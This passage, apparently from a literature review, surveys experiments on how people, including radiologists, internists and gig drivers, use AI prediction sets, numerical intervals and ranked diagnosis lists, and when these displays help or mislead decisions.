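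The 2026 version also defines its limit as a share of all cases, whereas the 2025 version defines it as a share of only the cases where the person had the right answer. If people are right in a fifth of cases, a limit of 5% of all cases would let the AI drop a quarter of their right answers. A user who asks for "at most 5% harm" needs to know which definition the system uses.

### Discretion and responsibility

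Limiting people to the set also changes who is responsible for a mistake. Noorani and colleagues assume that people, not AI systems, are accountable for decisions. But it's hard to hold a doctor accountable for missing ringworm when the doctor could not choose it. Part of the responsibility moves to whoever chose the coverage target without ever seeing the patient.

Straitouri and colleagues compare the restriction to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, and say an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. An off switch would let a doctor who is sure the set is wrong choose an answer outside it. But the doctor would again have to judge when to trust the AI, which is the problem the restriction was meant to solve. Requiring a written reason might limit the switch's use to cases where the doctor has strong evidence, such as a laboratory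 result that the model lacks. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement.

Another option is to ask for the person's answer first and always keep it in the set, which corresponds to a joint set with ε equal to zero. Under counterfactual monotonicity, this would remove counterfactual harm, because the set would contain the truth whenever the person was right alone. But the person's mistakes would stay in the set too, so a doctor who wrongly suspects ringworm could still choose it. Much of the advantage of restricted choice in simulations comes from removing such mistakes.

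## Experiments with numerical intervals

An interval around an estimated house price, such as $280,000 to $320,000 with 80% coverage, shows the seller the likely spread and that about one sale in five falls outside such ranges. The seller can also check their own estimate against it, since a guess of $350,000 is outside the range. But the interval doesn't show how the remaining risk is split between lower and higher prices, or whether $300,000 is more likely than $281,000.

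Experiments on intervals use three displays that are easy to confuse: a number alone, a number with an interval around it, and an interval alone. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that add an interval to a number. These experiments can show the effect of adding the interval, but not whether an interval could replace the number.

People give considerable weight to a recommended number even without an interval. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts, saw a single recommended figure, and revised their forecasts. They moved 65% of the way towards the figure when it came from a company's AI system, and 55% when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. With so few participants, the differences between advisers could easily be due to chance.

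### Adding an interval to a best guess

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments, 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 people in the United States. Participants first made their own predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw an adviser's best guess. A randomly chosen group also saw an interval around that guess. For a football game, one group read that a statistical model predicted 45 total points. The other group also read that there was a 75% chance the total would be between 30 and 60.

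Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. In nine studies, they chose for each prediction whether to submit their own number or the adviser's. In the third study, they made one choice for all the games. In the tenth and eleventh, they could revise their number freely, so the researchers measured the weight of advice in those two studies. The sixth and twelfth studies presented the adviser as a person, and the other ten presented it as a statistical model.

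| Study | What people predicted | Stated coverage | Followed best guess alone | Followed best guess with interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basketball points | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | no |
| 2 | basketball points | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | yes |
| 3 | basketball points, one choice for all games | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | yes |
| 4 | baseball hits | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | no |
| 5 | baseball hits | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | no |
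| 6 | baseball hits, random advice | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | yes |
| 7 | baseball hits, good or random advice | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | no |
| 8 | football points | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | yes |
| 9 | football points | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | yes |
| 10 | football points | 75% | weight 0.30 | weight 0.32 | no |
| 11 | US deaths from Covid-19 | 95% | weight 0.48 | weight 0.52 | yes |
| 12 | other people's survey answers | 75% or 95% | 34.8% | 40.6% or 40.8% | yes |

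People followed the advice more with an interval in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was significant in seven. In the fourth study they followed it slightly less, but the drop was well within chance. Participants in that study had no information about how many hits a baseball game usually produces, and 14% of them made extreme predictions. Half of their choices already favoured the model's number, perhaps because they had so little information, so the interval may have had less room to increase how often they followed the advice.

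The effects are small. In the sports studies, the interval made people about three percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's number. In the Covid-19 study, someone whose first estimate was 20,000 deaths away from the model's moved about 800 deaths further towards it if they saw an interval. In three studies, the researchers let people see the adviser's past predictions and results, but this didn't noticeably change the effect.

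One likely reason for the effect is that an interval makes an adviser look more accurate. In the twelfth study, people rated the accuracy of the same best guesses at 5.37 out of 9 without an interval, 5.67 with a 75% interval and 5.77 with a 95% interval. Their ratings of their own predictions barely changed. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that advisers who acknowledge that the future is uncertain seem more credible.

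Another reason is that people use the interval to check their own number. The next table divides the results of four of the studies by whether a person's first estimate lay inside the interval. For people who saw only the best guess, it uses the interval they would have seen.

| Study | First estimate inside: best guess alone | Inside: with interval | First estimate outside: best guess alone | Outside: with interval |
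|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, random advice | 26.2% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| 9, football | 23.6% | 26.5% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| 11, Covid-19 | weight 0.43 | weight 0.37 | weight 0.49 | weight 0.56 |
| 12, 95% interval | 31.7% | 28.2% | 36.3% | 46.3% |

In eight of the 11 studies that allowed this comparison, the interval made people outside it significantly more likely to follow the advice. Among people inside it, the effect was weaker, and in the Covid-19 study it was significantly negative. An interval can therefore make some people more likely to follow advice and others less likely, which an average over everyone partly hides. Gaertig and Simmons did not plan this analysis in advance, but the pattern among people outside the interval is consistent enough to be convincing.

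### Is more following better?

In most of these studies, the models' best guesses were closer to the truth than participants' own predictions. This was true in the Covid-19 study and in every sports study with good advice. Participants in nearly all of these studies still kept their own number more often than not, so relying more on the model improved their predictions on average.

In the sixth study, the interval made people follow the adviser more even though the adviser's guesses were random and worse than participants' own predictions. The increase was 13 percentage points among people whose own estimate fell outside the interval. They presumably concluded that their estimate was wrong, when the interval was in the wrong place.

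The seventh study gave some people good advice and others random advice. People followed good advice about eight percentage points more often than random advice, and the interval did not detectably change that gap. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the interval may have raised the level of reliance without improving discrimination. However, the interval's overall effect in that study was not significant, which weakens this evidence.

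The twelfth study also shows that people can find an overconfident interval persuasive. The researchers randomly set the best guess to be exactly right, off by 5 or, in two cases out of five, off by 11. The 95% intervals extended at most 10 on either side of the guess, so about 40% of them missed the right answer. People received no feedback and followed this advice more than the same guesses without intervals. Language models' own intervals missed even more often in some tests, so adding them to answers could make people trust those answers too much.

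The intervals in these studies also could do little to help people distinguish good advice from bad. In the sports studies, the interval had the same width for every game, such as 15 points on either side in football, so it did not indicate which games were harder to predict. That is the main information a well-designed interval provides. The results show what happens when an adviser adds an interval, but not how well people use differences in width.

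### Narrow estimates and wide ones

Other research suggests that people dislike wide intervals. In the 1990s, Yaniv and Foster described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which people often prefer a narrow estimate that just misses the truth to a wide one that contains it.

Suppose a house sells for $325,000 after one adviser predicted $200,000 to $400,000 and another predicted $300,000 to $320,000. Only the first interval contains the price, but a buyer who used the midpoint would have been $25,000 off with the first adviser and $15,000 off with the second. The preference for the narrow estimate can therefore be reasonable, but it also gives advisers an incentive to make their intervals narrower than the evidence supports. Gaertig and Simmons cite a study by Radzevick and Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

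This seems to conflict with the twelfth study, where people followed 75% and 95% intervals equally often, but those two intervals described the same uncertainty. If the best guess was that 56 of 100 people prefer politics to sports, the 75% interval was 50 to 62 and the 95% interval was 46 to 66. The second was wider only because it had a higher coverage level, so it was reasonable to treat both alike. The study doesn't show how people respond when an interval is wider because the adviser knows less.

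### AI estimates shown as a range

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) varied the width of the intervals and showed them without a separate best guess. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. They then saw an interval described as coming from an AI system and could revise their estimate. The narrowest intervals extended 3% on either side of a central price, and the widest extended 90%.

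People relied less on wider intervals, which was sensible because the researchers had placed the midpoints of these intervals further from the true price. For a house worth $100,000 and an uncertainty of 40%, the midpoint was either $70,000 or $130,000, so anyone who adopted it as their estimate would have been off by $30,000.

Whether a person's first estimate lay inside the interval mattered even more than the interval's width. For the narrowest intervals, the fitted model gives the advice a weight, measured against the midpoint, of nearly 0.9 when the first estimate lay outside the interval and only about 0.3 when it lay inside. As intervals widened, the weight fell for estimates outside them but hardly changed for estimates inside. The result resembles that of Gaertig and Simmons, although a low weight for estimates inside an interval doesn't mean that people ignored the interval.

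In the same experiment, one group read that the AI was uncertain because prices vary in ways the data do not capture, and the other read that it had seen too few similar houses. The explanation made no significant difference. In a second experiment with another 80 people, half saw only an interval and half also saw separate ratings for the two sources of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The two groups' average weights were similar, at 0.48 and 0.45. Among people who saw the ratings, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, the median weight was zero, so at least half the responses showed no movement towards the midpoint.

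Holstein and colleagues excluded responses that moved away from the midpoint or overshot it by more than a fifth of the gap. Some were probably careless, but others may have been deliberate rejections of the advice, so the averages may overstate reliance. Neither experiment included a group that saw a single price, so the experiments show that people respond to an interval's width but not that an interval is better than a single price.

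In an earlier experiment, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) compared single answers with intervals. For *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, they asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. One group saw the model's predicted age. Another saw only a range spanning the model's three most likely ages, such as 27 to 29 or 27 to 35, and read that a wider range meant more uncertainty.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
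|---|---|
| No advice | 10.0 |
| Predicted age | 8.4 |
| Range of the three most likely ages | 8.0 |
| Model's prediction used without a person | 8.5 |

People shown the range did slightly better than those shown the single age, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had about 83 people per group and was designed to detect differences of a full year, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.4 years. A third group saw the single predicted age attributed to a friendly AI character named Pat, and their average error was also 8.0. These results make it hard to attribute the gain to the uncertainty information.

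When people tended to guess an age well and the model did badly, the single prediction could make their guesses worse. Among the three most successful displays, only the range did not significantly reduce accuracy in these cases. A range may leave more room for a person's own judgment, but the lack of a significant loss does not prove that there was none. The ranges also had no stated coverage. A range of 27 to 29 probably missed the true age often, since the model was off by 8.5 years on average.

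Like the measurements, people's comments on such displays are mixed. *EUCA* (2021) asked people about AI outputs that combined a number with a range and a level of certainty. Some used the range to see how far their own estimate was from the AI's, and one person pricing a house liked the room it left for bargaining. Others preferred a narrow range or a single number, and one complained that the range showed "too much fluctuation". High certainty could also lead people who disagreed with the AI to give up their own judgment.

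Intervals in AI advice do not always describe the uncertainty of the answer. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested house-price predictions with intervals in the explanations rather than around the predicted price. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, but this doesn't show whether a price range would have helped them.

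### Weather forecasts

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc found that people made economically better decisions and trusted weather forecasts more when the forecasts included numerical uncertainty. Including it also reduced the harm that forecast errors did to trust and decisions. Numerical uncertainty can be a probability, such as the chance of freezing, so this finding supports intervals only indirectly. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc found similar benefits across several hypothetical weather and climate decisions, but the best way to express the uncertainty varied between situations.

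*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which people saw either a single forecast temperature or a forecast with an 80% interval. Those with intervals were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. They also made better decisions about whether to issue a freeze warning, because they could see whether the freezing point lay inside the interval.

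If the interval for the night's lowest temperature is 34 to 42°F, a freeze is fairly unlikely. That may be all that someone with a few hardy plants needs to know. A fruit grower who could lose a whole crop might still want protection against the roughly 10% chance of a temperature below 34°F, assuming the forecast is equally likely to miss in either direction. An interval helps most when the threshold for action lies well inside or well outside it.

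The experiments also found that an interval can reduce the uncertainty people perceive. Savelli and Joslyn asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. People who had seen only one number gave a wider range than people who had seen an interval. They already knew that forecasts can be wrong, and without an interval they overestimated by how much. For familiar quantities such as temperature, an interval may help mainly by limiting people's doubts.

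### How people misread intervals

Many participants in the weather experiments mistook the interval for a forecast of how the temperature would change over the day. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes how Savelli and Joslyn drew a bracket around the forecast temperature to show the 80% interval. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of people read the top of the bracket as the day's high and the bottom as the night's low. The researchers call this a deterministic construal error, in which a reader mistakes a statement about uncertainty for a definite prediction.

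People made the error at about the same rate when the researchers changed the graphic to use broken lines, blurred ends, a reversed bracket or a key placed inside the forecast. Adding a separate line from the day's high to the night's low, to show that the bracket meant something else, didn't help either. Some people made the error when the forecast gave one temperature and a plus-or-minus figure. When the researchers removed the graphic and described the interval in words, 94% of people identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

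The misreading led some people to issue the wrong warnings, but average decision quality was no worse with the bracket than with the text, so a study that measured only decisions could have missed the error. In many studies, researchers also tell participants in advance that a graphic shows uncertainty, but users of a real product may not know this. Home buyers could similarly misread a price tool that prints "$280,000 to $320,000" as showing the seller's minimum and the asking price.

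Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found the same misreading and confirmed that removing the graphic eliminated it. They also found that people's estimates of the chances of a temperature inside the interval and beyond it could add up to more than 100%. Differences in numerical skill and working memory only partly explained these errors. The inflated probabilities were not consistently related to worse decisions, which suggests that people can use an interval to make decisions without fully understanding it.

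Readers who understand what an interval is can also misjudge how likely the values inside it are. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 200 students the average annual rainfall of fictional towns, each with a 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% interval. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance of between 18 and 42. The students estimated how likely the next year's rainfall was to fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. Every interval implied the same bell-shaped distribution, so the right answers were always about 38%, 68% and 86%.

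For 60% intervals, a flat distribution best fit the answers of 32 of the 194 students in the analysis, rising to 94 for 95% intervals. These students seem to have assumed that every amount of rainfall in the range was equally likely. The 95% interval extended 12 inches on either side of its midpoint, so they put the chance of rainfall being within 6 inches of the midpoint at about half of 95%, or 48%, instead of 68%.

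Students with better maths scores were no less likely to make this mistake. Three answers are too few to identify the exact distribution a person has in mind, but the students' estimates were also less accurate overall with 90% and 95% intervals than with 60% and 75% ones. The high coverage levels statisticians usually use may therefore be a poor choice for readers who need to know where the truth probably lies. The students also saw the average next to each interval, so adding a central number doesn't reliably solve the problem.

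Displays that show the whole distribution can work better than intervals. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports an experiment by Greis and colleagues in which people combined conflicting readings from several sensors. People who saw single numbers tended to take a simple average, while those who saw the uncertainty gave more weight to reliable sensors. They weighted the sensors better with dot plots and probability curves than with intervals.

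### Production planning

When mistakes in one direction cost more than mistakes in the other, the best decision depends on where values are likely to fall within the interval. Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked people to decide how much of several products to make for the following week. People received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. In some cases, each unit of unmet demand cost twice as much as each unsold unit, and in others the costs were reversed.

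The intervals did not improve decisions. They also made people less likely to adjust production properly for the unequal costs, which is surprising because that adjustment requires information about uncertainty.

An example shows why the task is hard. Suppose demand has a bell-shaped distribution centred on 100 units, with a 95% interval of 60 to 140, and a shortage costs twice as much per unit as a surplus. An extra unit is worth making while twice the chance that someone wants it exceeds the chance that nobody does. The planner should therefore add units until the chance of a shortage falls to one-third, at about 109 units.

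The same uncertainty gives a 50% interval of 86 to 114. To reach 109, the planner has to go about a fifth of the way from the midpoint to the top of the 95% interval, but nearly two-thirds of the way to the top of the 50% interval. Neither display directly shows how far to go. A planner who always picks the midpoint makes too few units, and one who picks the top of the 95% interval makes far too many.

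The max-min rule gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the coverage level. The planner chooses the quantity at which the worst possible shortage costs as much as the worst possible surplus:

| Interval | Range | Production under the max-min rule | Production with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86 to 114 | 105 | 109 |
| 85% | 71 to 129 | 110 | 109 |
| 95% | 60 to 140 | 113 | 109 |

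The 85% interval comes closest in this example. Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson likewise found that 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions if people applied a simple heuristic proposed in their paper. But their participants' actual decisions did not improve with intervals. A designer who knows the costs could also avoid the problem by recommending 109 units directly.

Describing good and bad outcomes in words does not seem to help either. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal showed some people only past sales and gave others scenarios for future demand as well. The people who got scenarios made production decisions that were further from the best level.

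These results differ from those of the weather experiments partly because the decisions are different. Someone deciding whether to issue a freeze warning has two options, and can often choose by checking which side of a threshold the interval is on. A production planner has to choose an exact quantity, and the best quantity depends on the shape of the distribution and the costs.

### Where intervals and sets of labels differ

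People use intervals and sets of labels in some of the same ways. They can check whether their own answer is included and take a short set or a narrow interval as a sign that the model is more certain. Sets and intervals can also mislead people who trust them, as wrong sets did in the experiment by Babbar and colleagues and random intervals did in the sixth study by Gaertig and Simmons.

The main difference between an interval and an unordered set is that an interval has a midpoint, which can act as an implied best guess. Someone who reads "$280,000 to $320,000" and has no other information can choose $300,000 and be at most $20,000 off if the interval contains the true value. The midpoint is also the best choice under the max-min rule when errors in both directions are equally bad. An unordered set such as {psoriasis, eczema} has no middle, so a doctor who considers both mistakes equally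 bad has to look for further evidence. Listing the more likely condition first would imply a best guess, but only if the doctor knows what the order means.

None of these experiments directly tested how often people treat the midpoint as the advice. To calculate the weight of advice, Holstein and colleagues assumed that people do. This assumption is plausible even for people who think every value in the interval is equally likely, since the midpoint gives them the smallest average error.

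The midpoint of an interval can differ from the model's best guess. One Covid-19 forecast in the studies by Gaertig and Simmons had a best guess of 146,000 deaths and an interval of 140,000 to 158,000. A person who saw only the interval might have settled on its midpoint, 149,000. That was closer than the best guess to the actual figure of 152,870, but a designer can't count on the midpoint being more accurate.

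The midpoint can even be one of the least likely values. Suppose a plot of land will sell for about $300,000 without planning permission and about $500,000 with it. An interval that covers both prices must also include everything between them, and its midpoint, $400,000, is an unlikely price. A set containing only the two likely prices would describe the situation better.

With numerical advice, a person can also compromise by moving their estimate part of the way towards the interval. A doctor who suspects ringworm and reads the set {psoriasis, eczema} cannot compromise in this way and has to keep the original diagnosis, change it or order a test.

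## Studies of professionals and everyday users at work

Doctors used sets of possible answers long before AI systems produced them. When symptoms fit several conditions, a doctor lists those conditions in a differential diagnosis and shortens the list as test results arrive. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, argue that prediction sets suit medicine for this reason. Even if the format is familiar, a list from an AI system may not improve a doctor's decisions. The evidence on whether it does, and on how people in other jobs and in everyday life respond to sets and ranges, comes from experiments on past cases, interviews and one field study.

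### Doctors with a language model's list

For *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 20 American internists 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Two doctors with similar experience read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using internet searches and reference works. The other could also question AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for medicine. The suggested opening question was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons.

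| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The last column is the coverage of each list. Doctors included the right diagnosis more often with AMIE than with search, but they put it first only slightly more often. The better coverage would help a doctor who orders tests for everything on the list, while one who immediately treats the most likely condition would do about as well with a search engine.

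The seven-point gap in coverage probably understates AMIE's advantage, because the doctors who used it happened to start with worse lists. Doctors using AMIE added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and removed it from 11, a net gain of 62, while those using search added it to 37 and removed it from 12, a net gain of 25. Longer lists account for some of the improvement, since the median list grew from six diagnoses to eight with AMIE and to seven with search. But specialists also rated the lists made with AMIE as more appropriate, so the extra diagnoses weren't just padding.

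A ranked list like AMIE's has no coverage guarantee. Its ten entries included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of these 302 puzzles, and among the four largest specialties the rate varied from 45.5% for the 33 children's cases to 70.0% for the ten psychiatry cases. A doctor therefore has no figure for how likely the list is to include a new patient's diagnosis. Using calibration to choose where to cut the list couldn't fix this, because the full list missed the diagnosis in about four cases out of ten.

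Doctors using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone on both measures. In interviews, they described discarding suggestions they considered wrong or irrelevant. McDuff and colleagues suggest that doctors also stuck too closely to their first list, and several doctors noticed that their follow-up questions could lead the model towards a wrong conclusion. The experiment can't separate these causes. It shows that a conversation built around a list can help, but it can't show whether the list was the reason, because no group saw a single diagnosis.

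AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a model from 2023, but newer models can still be weak at this task. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, describes an April 2026 study by Succi and colleagues in which language models generally reached the right final diagnosis but did worse at keeping a broad list of possibilities open. A model that gives good single answers may therefore still list the wrong alternatives.

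### A list against a single diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, another experiment on past cases. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, answering in free text. One group had no AI advice, and the other three saw one of these outputs from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little explanation, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

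| Advice | Top diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed a correct top diagnosis | Followed a wrong top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Single diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

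Where the table gives a range, one figure is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and the other is for cases where it was wrong. The single diagnosis did 2.5 points better than the list, a difference well within chance. Only the reasoning clearly helped, and it did 9.7 points better than the list.

The list had little room to do better, because its four extra diagnoses per patient covered only one more patient. It contained the correct diagnosis for 16 of the 20 patients, while the single diagnosis was correct for 15. In one of the paper's examples, a woman had melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list began with metastatic carcinoma and offered four alternatives, none of them melanoma, while the step-by-step version gave the correct diagnosis.

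The most worrying result is that radiologists often accepted the list's first entry when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can make people less likely to think of anything that isn't on it. They cite older research in which people overlooked causes missing from fault trees, which are diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure. That could explain why radiologists failed to find an answer outside the list, but not why they preferred its first entry to the other four. The ranking may be responsible, since it turns the first entry into a recommendation, which an unordered set doesn't do.

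However, the three groups did not see the same mistakes. GPT-4 produced each kind of advice separately, and its top diagnosis was wrong for five patients in the single-diagnosis version, seven in the list version and four in the version with reasoning. The list's errors may also have been more plausible. When the researchers kept only the patients for whom all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, the list did best instead. Radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, compared with 77.6% without advice. For accuracy to be that high, GPT-4 must have diagnosed most of these patients correctly. The list still did worse than the reasoning in another analysis that adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors.

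The experiment is therefore good evidence that a list of five diagnoses is not necessarily better than a single one, even for specialists with an average of 13.6 years of experience, but weaker evidence that lists are harmful. The list was also uncalibrated and always had five entries, whereas a conformal set could have shrunk to one diagnosis for the easier patients.

### Conformal sets and intervals for clinicians

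Experiments in which clinicians see conformal output are at an early stage. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) describes preliminary experiments on past cases. A conformal method marks medical findings as present or absent, and a model that handles images and text then writes guidance for the physician. The physician reviews only the findings marked as present, so they cannot correct a finding wrongly marked as absent. The safety of this form of restricted choice depends on the error rate. The paper reports results at a setting that allows the system to miss, on average, up to 45% of the findings that are present. A stricter setting would miss fewer but raise more false alarms. The two research questions are whether the guidance improves decisions and whether it works better than the conformal set alone, so neither compares a set with a single answer.

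*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered trial from the University of California, San Francisco, will test intervals more directly, but it is listed as not yet recruiting. Researchers plan to show 100 clinicians eight simulated patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The clinicians will estimate the probability of five diagnoses, see an AI system's probabilities and then revise their own. Some displays will include a 95% interval around each probability, and the predictions for half the patients will be deliberately misleading. The trial could show whether an interval helps clinicians recover from bad advice, which the experiments on sports forecasts left doubtful. Because the intervals will describe uncertainty about a probability, as in "30%, range 20 to 40%", the results won't carry over directly to a set of diagnoses.

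More is known about withholding advice altogether, which amounts to returning the set of all answers. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians who had to diagnose and treat hospital patients. Hiding potentially unreliable predictions reduced the damage that inaccurate AI did to the clinicians' accuracy. So for some patients, giving no answer can be better than giving a poor one. The experiment did not set out to test whether giving no answer is better than giving a short list.

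### Ruling conditions in or out

Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians from one large hospital system to find out where doctors might use prediction sets. The clinicians were a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow, with between 5 and 20 years of experience in medical imaging. From the interviews, the researchers developed two uses for prediction sets.

One use of set-valued advice is to rule out a dangerous condition. A patient with a suspected stroke may need a drug that dissolves blood clots, but the drug would make things worse if the stroke came from bleeding. Doctors therefore order a CT scan first to rule out bleeding. A set of AI predictions would support giving the drug only if it excluded bleeding.

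For this decision, the hospital needs high coverage among patients with a bleed, which ordinary coverage does not guarantee. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with suspected stroke have a bleed, and the sets have 95% coverage. The sets may then be wrong for 50 patients, all of whom could be among the 100 with a bleed. In that case, half of the patients for whom the drug is most dangerous would appear safe to treat. The hospital can get the coverage it needs by calibrating only on patients with a bleed, but a 99% target would require at least 99 past cases of bleeding, and a dependable threshold would take many more.

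The other use is to rule conditions in. In an emergency department, a set could list the critical conditions a patient might have, so that staff treat the most urgent patients first. Lu and colleagues think sets suit this task because the list of possible conditions is long and some are more worrying in combination. But the clinician's own example was closer to ruling conditions out. If software reported that three of a doctor's 20 patients almost certainly had nothing abnormal, the doctor might discharge those three after a quick look instead of waiting for a radiologist.

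In the interviews, the radiologist also objected to showing probabilities, saying "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%", and preferred a few categories, such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". Categories are easier to read, but the designer, rather than the doctor, then has to choose the cutoffs between them. One set of cutoffs might not suit every scan, the neuroradiologist explained, because the threshold for concern depends on whether a scan is a routine check or a search for a particular problem.

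Two of the four clinicians thought that, in some contexts, software should not show low-confidence predictions. In the interview study *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians complained that AI tends to give an answer even when they would remain unsure or consider several possibilities. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

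These interviews identify decisions for which a set could be useful, but four people from one hospital system can't show how common the need is. Lu and colleagues then tested several methods on photographs of skin conditions. They scored whether the sets included the right cancer for patients who had one and left out all cancers for patients who did not. No clinician used the sets to make a decision in that test.

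### Gig drivers with earnings estimates

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a field study with 51 drivers who worked for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A tool recommended which hours to work and estimated the earnings for each hour from what other drivers had made. The drivers used it for seven days within a two-week period while doing their normal work and were free to ignore it.

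The researchers divided the drivers among four versions. The basic version showed average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. The third added to each average a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges but worded them more cautiously, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. No version showed a range without an average, so the study tests the effect of adding a range to an average.

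Chen and colleagues expected the daily figures to increase trust and reliance, and the ranges to reduce both by making the tool's possible errors more visible.

| Version | Trust before use | Daily trust | Trust after the week | Kept relying on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly averages | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
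| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 0.59 |

Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three columns show a statistical model's estimates for drivers who felt they had earned less than the tool predicted, so the differences between rows matter more than the values themselves.

Ranges significantly increased the drivers' trust before they had used the tool, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The increase fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think an adviser is more accurate when the advice includes an interval. The advantage over the basic version was smaller and no longer significant during the week, and the cautious wording had eliminated it by the end.

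Drivers with daily averages or cautiously worded ranges were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool than drivers with the basic version, although they didn't trust it more. Chen and colleagues call their prediction about ranges "partially supported". That description is generous, because neither version with ranges significantly reduced trust or reliance on any measure compared with the basic version. The support comes from drivers trusting ranges less when the wording was more cautious.

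The reliance measure counted drivers as cutting back if they planned to use the tool less, planned to pause it, or didn't complete the next day's survey. A driver who got tired of the surveys would therefore be counted the same way as one who had stopped believing the estimates, and only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days. With about 13 drivers per version and many comparisons, one or two of the significant differences could easily be due to chance.

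How earnings compared with the estimates had a clearer effect. Drivers reported more trust, and were more likely to keep relying on the tool, when they felt they had earned at least as much as estimated. This is a problem for any tool that shows an average, because earnings will fall below even a perfectly accurate average on many days. A range could in theory reduce the disappointment by showing that bad days are normal. Chen and colleagues' best-fitting models included no such effect, but a study this small could easily have missed one.

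Seven drivers also gave interviews, and four of them had seen ranges. Three of those four liked the ranges and said they paid at least somewhat more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. One of them lost trust in the tool largely because the pessimistic figures seemed too low. He and another driver found it hard to imagine anyone earning so little.

Adding up pessimistic hourly estimates can make a pessimistic weekly estimate far too low. Suppose a driver works 20 hours a week, averages $25 an hour, and earns $12 or less in the worst tenth of hours. Adding up 20 hours at $12 gives $240 for a bad week. But if hourly earnings are independent and follow a bell curve, good and bad hours largely cancel out, and only one week in ten would fall below about $440. If a designer uses $240 as the low end of the weekly range, experienced drivers are right to find the range absurd.

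### What everyday users say about ranges and lists

*EUCA* is an interview study with 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. They imagined using AI to price their house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on identifying birds. They then looked at cards showing what the system might display and chose the most useful ones. For numbers, the cards showed a single estimate and a range. For labels, they showed the three most likely answers with their probabilities.

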